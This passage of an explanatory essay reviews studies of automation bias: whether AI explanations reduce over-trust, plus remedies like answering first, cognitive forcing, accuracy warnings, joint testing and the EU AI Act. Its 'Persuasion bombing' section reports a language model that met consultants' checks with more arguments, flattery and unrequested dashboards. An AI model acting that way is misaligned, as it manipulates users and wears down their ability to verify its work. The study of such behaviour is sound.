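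Users can often recognize an unfamiliar case without understanding the system. A hospital can record which scanners and patients the system's tests covered, and warn doctors when a case falls outside that range. Developers can test the system at many hospitals, or build it to give no answer when the input looks unusual. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know how a drug works can still know that its trials excluded pregnant women.

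This reply works only for differences that someone has thought of. If nobody had noticed the markers, nobody would have listed them among the test conditions, and a scan without one would look ordinary. More varied testing makes such surprises less likely but can't rule them out. Shen concedes part of this point, accepting that seeing inside a system can help when its users can't fully specify what they want from it, and can reduce how much data they need to judge it.

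He also points out that a user who relies on an explanation has to ask whether it is trustworthy. Hatherley and colleagues share this worry about explanations attached to a black box afterwards, and add that explaining how a system reached an answer is different from justifying belief in it. The case for reasons therefore supports interpretable models more strongly than it supports explanations of black boxes.

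An AI's reasons are also useful to experts because they often know something about a case that the system doesn't. In a second experiment, described by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Chan tested whether people recognize this. An AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

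This should have made the explanation more valuable. If it showed that the AI had based its rating on the gap, the AI had probably misread a harmless fact, and participants could discount its warning. Otherwise, the warning still stood. Yet the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, perhaps because they felt they now knew enough. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experiment took them through the logic step by step. People who behave this way at work will decline to see an AI's explanation just when they know enough to use it to catch a mistake.

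## Do explanations reduce over-trust?

Few researchers have tested whether people catch an AI system's mistakes when they can see its reasons, though regulators and companies often assume they will. Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* reports that a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 126, or 0.7%, that backed their claims with tests on people. The team had expected 30% to 40%.

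Most tests so far suggest that explanations do little to reduce over-reliance. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites five earlier studies as evidence of this. When the AI was wrong, people who used it still made worse decisions on average than they would have made alone.

### A clear model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 lay people used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of New York apartments. The model was a weighted sum of an apartment's features. Some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the prediction. Some people had a model with two features and others had one with eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation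 differed.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people followed the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prediction.

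The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which few buyers would pay. People with the model priced this apartment higher than people without it, and those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated figure than those who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people correct large errors less when they saw the weights? |
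|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes, for the same apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people who are busy reading the model's weights pay less attention to the apartment and miss its odd layout. The first two experiments had another possible explanation, because people gave their final price with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the weights had guessed the prediction accurately, so the guess on their screen was too high. Black-box users had apparently assumed that the model would allow for the layout,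 and their lower guesses may have pulled their final prices down.

The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and people who saw the weights still corrected the model less than people who didn't, so the guesses can't be the whole explanation. When a red message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, everyone corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a clear difference.

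Information overload could explain that result, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so the clear version added just a few numbers to the screen. The weights may also have given people a reason to accept the high price. Someone who sees that each bathroom adds $350,000 knows why the model prices a three-bathroom apartment so high, and may not ask whether a buyer would agree. A warning about the layout would help with either problem.

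Staff at Tapestry overruled a clear model too often, which DeStefano and colleagues blamed on overconfident troubleshooting. Participants in the apartment experiment corrected a clear model too little when it was badly wrong. In both experiments, people could follow the model's workings but still had trouble telling when to overrule it.

### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

The weights in the apartment experiments were what the model actually used, but a language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested such reasons in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a social-impact competition run by MIT Solve. They made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation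 to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

Of the 228 participants, 72 were experts and 156 were screeners from the wider community, according to *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the research. Press accounts describe all 228 as experienced evaluators. The recommendations came from GPT-4 and affected experts and screeners in similar ways.

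*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators made the decision the AI recommended 54% of the time without seeing its recommendation and about 75% of the time when they saw it, with or without a rationale. If nobody moved away from the AI's answer, the recommendation changed about 21 of every 46 decisions that would otherwise have differed from it. Lane and colleagues put the increase at 19%, which probably means percentage points, since a rise from 54% to 75% is a 39% relative increase.

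It is unclear whether AI advice with a rationale led to better decisions than no AI at all, because two versions of the research by Lane and colleagues differ. In their 2025 abstract, they report that evaluators did better with AI help than without it, whether or not it included a rationale, and that rationales brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which unexplained recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Adding a rationale did not improve on the bare recommendation in either version.

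The newer version also reports that rationales raised compliance, which is hard to reconcile with equal agreement rates of 75%. Rounding might hide a small increase. The effect may also have been concentrated in recommendations to reject, which Wright reports evaluators were especially likely to follow when given rationales.

Evaluators' mix of errors changed when they followed those recommendations more often. Those who saw rationales let fewer weak proposals through, but they also rejected more good ones. "Good" means that a panel of four experts thought the proposal should advance, since nobody yet knew which projects would succeed. If a rationale leads an evaluator to reject five more weak proposals and five more good ones, her accuracy stays the same, but the competition loses five good ideas.

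Wright quotes the researchers' explanation that rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". An eye-tracking result in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) supports the idea that people check less. Experts tried a tool that advises on nurses' shift plans, and when the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. Several linked explanations to greater trust and willingness to act on the advice. But the experts did not accept significantly more of it, so looking less at the evidence doesn't always change the decision.

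How people read a rationale also matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators who engaged more closely with rejections based on objective criteria overruled the AI more often, especially when they had a rationale. Explanations are meant to have this effect. But evaluators chose how closely to engage, so the careful ones may have differed from the rest in other ways.

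Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. None of the versions made people meaningfully more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone did. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive versions may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Another experiment should test this before anyone relies on it.

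The screening experiment comes close to testing the claim about experts. Some of the evaluators were experts, one group received unexplained advice, and everyone could use their own judgement instead. Lane and Boussioux (2025) also say the work imposed a high cognitive load. But no group had a lighter load, so the experiment can't show whether the load increased deference. And since the unexplained advice improved decisions, following it more often was reasonable on average. Evaluators who read a rationale rejected more good proposals, which is a clearer sign of over-trust.

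### Two opposed effects of seeming transparent

An explanation might help people spot bad advice, but it might also make them less inclined to look for it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to measure both effects. They asked 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Each person answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered the data it received so that it was wrong on half of the cars. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

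Afterwards, participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings to estimate three paths from transparency to negative consultations (cases where a participant gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one).

Explanations can affect over-trust in three ways. First, as designers hope, people who can see the basis for a recommendation recognize a bad one and keep their own answer. Second, an AI that seems transparent also seems competent, so people accept its advice more readily. Third, an AI that seems to have reasoned its way to a decision also seems responsible for it, and people who feel less responsible for the result have less reason to check.

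total effect = direct effect + effect through trust + effect through responsibility

0.173 = −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217

A negative number means fewer negative consultations. The two harmful paths together outweighed the helpful one, so people who found the AI more transparent gave up more right answers.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the ratings, which people gave after finishing the task. People who had followed the AI might have rated it as clear and competent to justify their choice. The helpful path also appears only in the statistical model. In the raw data, transparency and negative consultations have a weak positive correlation (0.14). The model's direct effect comes from comparing people who gave the AI similar ratings for competence and responsibility.

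The experiment also doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm. The explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, so their estimated effect through these paths is 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03. The simple correlation between receiving explanations and making negative consultations was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

Matschak and colleagues emphasize that they found no significant path through trust or responsibility to positive consultations, in which people change a wrong answer to a right one. But the total effect of transparency on positive consultations was 0.174, almost the same as on negative ones. The simplest reading is that people who found the AI transparent changed their answers more often in both directions. On average, participants made about 1.0 negative and 0.6 positive consultations over the 12 cars, so an AI that was right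 half the time left them slightly worse off.

The participants were lay people, and they rated the task as difficult. An expert car dealer who saw that the AI had put great weight on a car's age might know at once whether that was a mistake, but most of these participants probably couldn't tell.

### Persuasion bombing

State of AI summarizes a field study in which more than 70 consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a language model when they doubted its written reasons. When a consultant checked a fact, objected or pointed out an inconsistency, the model gave more arguments for its original answer instead of revising it. It also added flattery, authoritative-sounding comparisons and dashboards that nobody had requested. Randazzo, Joshi and the other researchers call this persuasion bombing.

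Randazzo told MIT Sloan that people may accept the output because they are persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough". Unlike a consultant who is persuaded, one who is worn down may rely on the answer while still doubting it.

Persuasion bombing shows why asking a model to justify its answer is a poor way to check that answer. Each reply adds new claims that also need checking, so a consultant who began with one doubtful figure may soon have many, all from the same source. The analysts who worked with Claude Code also faced an agent that argued for one side, but researchers had instructed it to. The consultants triggered the model's arguments by trying to check its work.

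When a consultant's objection is mistaken, the model should explain why. A model that gave way to every objection would be no easier to check. To measure over-trust, researchers would have to compare how often consultants accepted wrong answers after this kind of argument with how often they did so when the model simply repeated its answer. The study is still useful evidence about experts, since the consultants were professionals actively looking for errors.

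### When explanations help

Some explanations do help. In an experiment reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), people who saw an AI's recommendations with explanations got 74% of answers right, compared with 68% for those who saw only the recommendations and 46% for those with no AI. The evidence is modest because only 19 people were in the group without explanations, and the statistical test appears to treat each person's answers as independent.

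An explanation is most likely to help when checking it takes less work than redoing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarized a passage and explained its summary. People could check the summary by reading the passage or by studying the explanation, which took about the same effort. Many did neither and accepted the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, a researcher quoted in the article, argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

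The explanation also has to show when the AI is wrong. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. People overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted words such as "research". But those overrides were no more accurate. An AI that relies on gender can still be right about a particular person, so the explanation gave people a reason to be suspicious without showing which answers were wrong.

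*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) has the same emphasis. According to its subtitle, explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning that people and AI together seldom outperform the better of the two alone.

In an invented example that combines the two conditions, a lawyer uses an AI system that is wrong on one contract in ten, and each error she misses takes an hour to fix. The system's answer is that a client may cancel a contract early.

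| Way of checking | Time it takes | Chance it catches an error | Average time saved | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole contract | 10 minutes | 90% | 5.4 minutes | No |
| Look up the clause that the AI cites | 1 minute | 60% | 3.6 minutes | Yes |
| Read the AI's fluent summary of its reasons | 1 minute | 1% | 0.06 minutes | No |

As with the pharmacist's prescriptions, the average time saved is 10% × the chance of catching an error × 60 minutes. The summary and the cited clause take equally long to check, but only the clause lets her compare the AI's answer with something other than its own account. If the AI had answered that the contract contains no right to cancel, it would have had no clause to cite, and she would have had to read the whole contract to check. The same difficulty may help explain why rationales for rejecting proposals misled evaluators. A claim that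 a proposal lacks evidence of demand is quick to read, but checking it means going back through the proposal.

The Israeli military personnel became less averse to AI when they saw more of the information behind a recommendation. They also had something to assess besides the recommendation itself.

Whether an explanation exposes an error also depends on who is looking at it. In the apartment experiments, participants could see the model's flaw on the screen, a weight of $350,000 per bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used that weight to work out which apartments the model would misprice. The researchers were looking for a flaw and had time to find one, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. An interpretable model may therefore help the people who test it more than the people who use it every day.

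And an explanation can't help anyone who doesn't look at it, as many of Chan's loan officers chose not to.

Deadlines may also stop people from using a good explanation, because they leave less time to check it, but none of these experiments compared explanations with and without a deadline.

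## What else reduces over-trust, and how can it be tested for?

Remedies other than explanations change when people see an AI's answer, make them think before accepting it, or warn them that it may be wrong. In recent trials, the most promising remedy was a warning attached to each answer. Two of these trials included doctors, but neither compared how the doctors behaved with and without time pressure.

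### Answering before the AI

A professional who records her own answer first can compare it with the AI's, and her employer can later count her negative consultations. But she may still change her answer after seeing the AI's. Participants in the drone simulation answered first and reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, 39 of them still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw diagnoses from a customized GPT-4 before giving their own, and the other group gave theirs first. In both groups the AI then set out where it and the physician disagreed and criticized each diagnosis.

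| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 27 | 43 |
| Average final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 10.5 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| AI's own list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The physicians who answered first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, so the AI helped them. The three-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. This isn't surprising because the AI scored 87% by itself, and people usually do better when they follow a good adviser closely. The trial therefore can't show whether answering first protects physicians from bad advice. Among those who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

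Answering first added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. Physicians who went first also typed their diagnoses into the system along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent list then often repeated them (last row of the table). A physician could easily mistake this for confirmation. Software can avoid the problem by having the AI answer before it receives the physician's diagnoses, then hiding its answer until she has committed to hers.

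Even real agreement between an expert and an AI can mislead. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If a psychologist records a wrong answer and the AI makes the same mistake, comparing the two will only make her more confident in it.

The best evidence on over-trust under time pressure still comes from the alien experiment, in which hurried lay people over-relied on the AI more when its recommendation came first.

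### Cognitive forcing

Answering first is one kind of cognitive forcing, an added step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to consider a second diagnosis before accepting the first. AI software can do something similar by delaying its advice or showing it only on request.

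*To Trust or to Think* found in 2021 that forcing reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did. It mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the people who enjoyed such thinking least were among those the chatbot misled most, so forcing may do little for the people who need it most.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tried a milder form, in which people saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 participants looked for the shortest route through a network. In another, 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and least likely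 with a full one.

So leaving a gap for people to fill had no advantage over telling them everything, perhaps because the tasks were easy to check. Adding up the lengths of the links on a route is simple, and if a full explanation makes it simpler still, forcing people to work out the rest themselves can improve little. A partial explanation might do better where a full one is long and persuasive but hard to verify, though the experiments didn't test that.

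*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people made psychiatric judgements about patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias that came from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Forcing may have failed because the question was so uncertain, and a pause gives people time to think but no new facts about the patient.

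People often dislike the designs that work best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* says users tend to find them frustrating or cumbersome, and Communications of the ACM reports that participants in the 2021 study disliked theirs. A researcher it quotes thinks professionals in medicine and law may be more willing to put up with them. But a 30-second step on each of 200 prescriptions would add 100 minutes to a pharmacist's day. With a queue at the counter, she may start typing anything into the box to make the advice appear.

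### Warnings about particular answers

A hospital could save much of that time by asking for extra thought only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings meant to do this with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the recommendations for three of the cases.

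In the trial, one group of physicians received a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. With each case, they also saw an accuracy rating for the recommendation and a traffic light in the matching colour. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

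This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the participants were professionals and the AI made serious mistakes. But physicians in the treatment group got the reminder and the ratings together, so the trial can't show which helped. The score also measures the quality of the physicians' reasoning, not how often they accepted a wrong recommendation.

To see how much a good warning light helps, suppose an AI is wrong on 10 of 100 cases. A doctor has time to check 20 of the 100, and she catches 80% of the errors in the cases she checks.

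| How she chooses the 20 cases | Errors among them | Errors she catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| By a light that detects most errors | 8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| By a light that shares the AI's blind spots | 2 | 1.6 | 8.4 |

The light in the last row is worse than no light, because it marks eight wrong answers as safe and makes the doctor surer of them. In the trial, the lights relied on other language models to recognize errors that researchers had planted. Models trained on similar text may be worse at recognizing each other's natural errors, so a hospital would need to test the lights on natural errors before relying on them.

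The form of the warning may matter too. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* says that people struggle to use percentages, and suggests labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" confidence. It also recommends that systems tell users which kinds of cases they handle badly. This would give new users some of the expertise with the tool that otherwise takes months to acquire.

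### Practice, pay and responsibility

Users could also acquire it by watching the system fail in training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course for second-year medical students, who heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised with an AI chatbot in a web application. Practice seems more promising than a lecture, since it can show students what particular errors look like. But the physicians who treated 60 imaginary patients didn't learn from outcomes alone that the AI's labels were meaningless, so a trainer probably has to point out the failures. This training also risks causing the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found.

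Rewards for accuracy made lay people more cautious in the "I don't know" experiments and may have weakened Shaw and Nave's effect, but people still accepted many wrong answers. The choice of what to reward also matters, since Chan's loan officers looked at the AI's reasons less when their bonus depended on loan repayment.

Making someone accountable for a decision also gives them more to lose from an error, but the fear of blame could push people towards an AI or away from it. A doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may face harder questions than one who followed it, so she may follow it against her better judgement. But In-Mind argues that people who are responsible for a decision feel a strong need to contribute to it, and that they often make an accurate system's answers worse. The article calls this *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it. None of the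 trials described here varied who would be held responsible for a mistake.

In-Mind warns against making people suspicious of everything an AI tells them, and the warning applies to every remedy for over-trust. It cites a study in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time on a lung-cancer diagnosis and an AI was right 80% of the time. Radiologists who became suspicious of all that AI's answers would do worse. A remedy has to help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and a trial can measure this only if it includes plenty of both.

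### Nurses and misleading predictions

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, ran a study built on this principle. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses took part. Each participant assessed ten patients from past intensive-care cases and rated their own concern about each one from 0 to 10. A good assessor would give high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

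Participants always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. In some cases they also saw an AI's prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, the AI's annotations highlighting relevant data, or both.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading, according to *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article by the three researchers.

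A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers compared each change in concern with how well participants could tell emergencies from other cases without AI. Suppose nurses working without AI give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 4, that is a loss of 3/3, or 100%, and they are no more worried about her than they would normally be about someone in no danger. A loss of 120% would lower the rating to 3.4, while a correct prediction that raised it from 7 to 8.8 would be a gain of 60%.

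The annotations offered little protection. With both annotations and a prediction, participants did about as well, or as badly, as with the prediction alone. Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told the university that it "swept everything else away". The data that contradicted the prediction were on the same screen, so this was automation bias even in the strict sense.

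The most worrying result is that participants using the AI misjudged some patients whom participants assessed without difficulty when working alone. The AI struggled with these patients, and participants using it mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Morey, Rayo and Woods say that AI seems to have changed how participants thought about the patients, and that the mistakes did not happen because people had stopped trying. That is plausible, but ratings of concern are only indirect evidence of how someone was thinking.

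The study is weaker evidence about experts. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would do. The study also didn't vary workload or time pressure. A nurse on a busy ward might rely on the red bar more because she has less time to read the chart, though she would also have the patient in front of her.

### Testing people and AI together

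In joint activity testing, researchers choose cases that range from ones the AI handles well to ones where it fails badly, then have people work through them with and without the AI. They report how well people do at each level of AI performance, whereas an ordinary evaluation would test the AI alone or average all the results.

An average can look excellent even with losses as large as those in the Ohio State study. Take the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and suppose for simplicity that every prediction is either fully right or badly misleading. If 5% are misleading:

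average change = (0.95 × 60%) − (0.05 × 108%) ≈ +52%

The average stays positive until about 36% of predictions are misleading. A hospital that saw only the 52% figure would buy the system, even though it would eliminate the nurses' ability to recognize an emergency in one patient in twenty.

Averages also treat all errors alike. In an invented example, a hospital compares two tools on 1,000 patients. Fifty of them are about to collapse but look stable to the software.

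| | Nurses alone | With tool A | With tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 950 ordinary patients | 95 | 19 | 57 |
| Errors on 50 patients about to collapse | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| Correct overall | 90.0% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Total harm, if an error on a collapsing patient does ten times as much | 145 | 469 | 157 |

Tool A has the best average but does by far the most harm. Tool B also does slightly more harm than having no tool, though its average is more than three points higher.

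Testers have to look for misleading cases deliberately, because a random sample may not contain any. If a failure affects one patient in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random patients has less than a 10% chance of including it. Morey, Rayo and Woods accept that even a deliberate search will miss failures nobody has imagined, so they advise against relying on fixing each failure as it appears. They want evaluations to concentrate on helping professionals notice and recover from unexpected failures.

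Joint activity testing is slower and more expensive than running software on stored data, and it takes expertise to design. Most of the team's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers invented the method and are developing software to make it easier to use, so independent evidence that it predicts failures in real hospitals would be valuable. But the basic argument for it doesn't depend on their results, because learning what people do when an AI is wrong requires watching them use it when it is wrong. Repeating the same cases with a deadline, or with a second patient to look after, would show the effect of pressure.

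### What the EU requires

Morey, Rayo and Woods complain that official guidance calls for human oversight without examining how AI affects the people who provide that oversight. One of their examples is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that supply systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

*Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes in full, lists what a provider must enable the people overseeing its AI system to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, stop the system safely, and remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Article calls automation bias.

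For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the Article also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. Two checkers who each independently catch 80% of false matches will together catch 96%, but the second check adds much less if both see the system's verdict first and defer to it.

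These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives their original start date as 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate.

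Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organizations that use the systems. The provider has to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias. But a deployer, such as a hospital or a police force, decides how many cases each person handles and how long they have for each, and the provider can do little if that is only ten seconds.

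Knowing about automation bias is also probably not enough. The robot in the drone simulation told participants it could make mistakes, and they followed its random advice anyway. The physicians in the traffic-light trial all had training in AI, yet those who also got accuracy information did better. A warning did help in the apartment experiment, but it identified the feature that had misled the model. None of these studies compared people who had only learned about automation bias with people who hadn't, so they don't prove that awareness is useless. But a nurse who knows she tends to over-rely on a system still doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. If she responds by trusting all of them a little less, she will catch some errors and reject some good advice.
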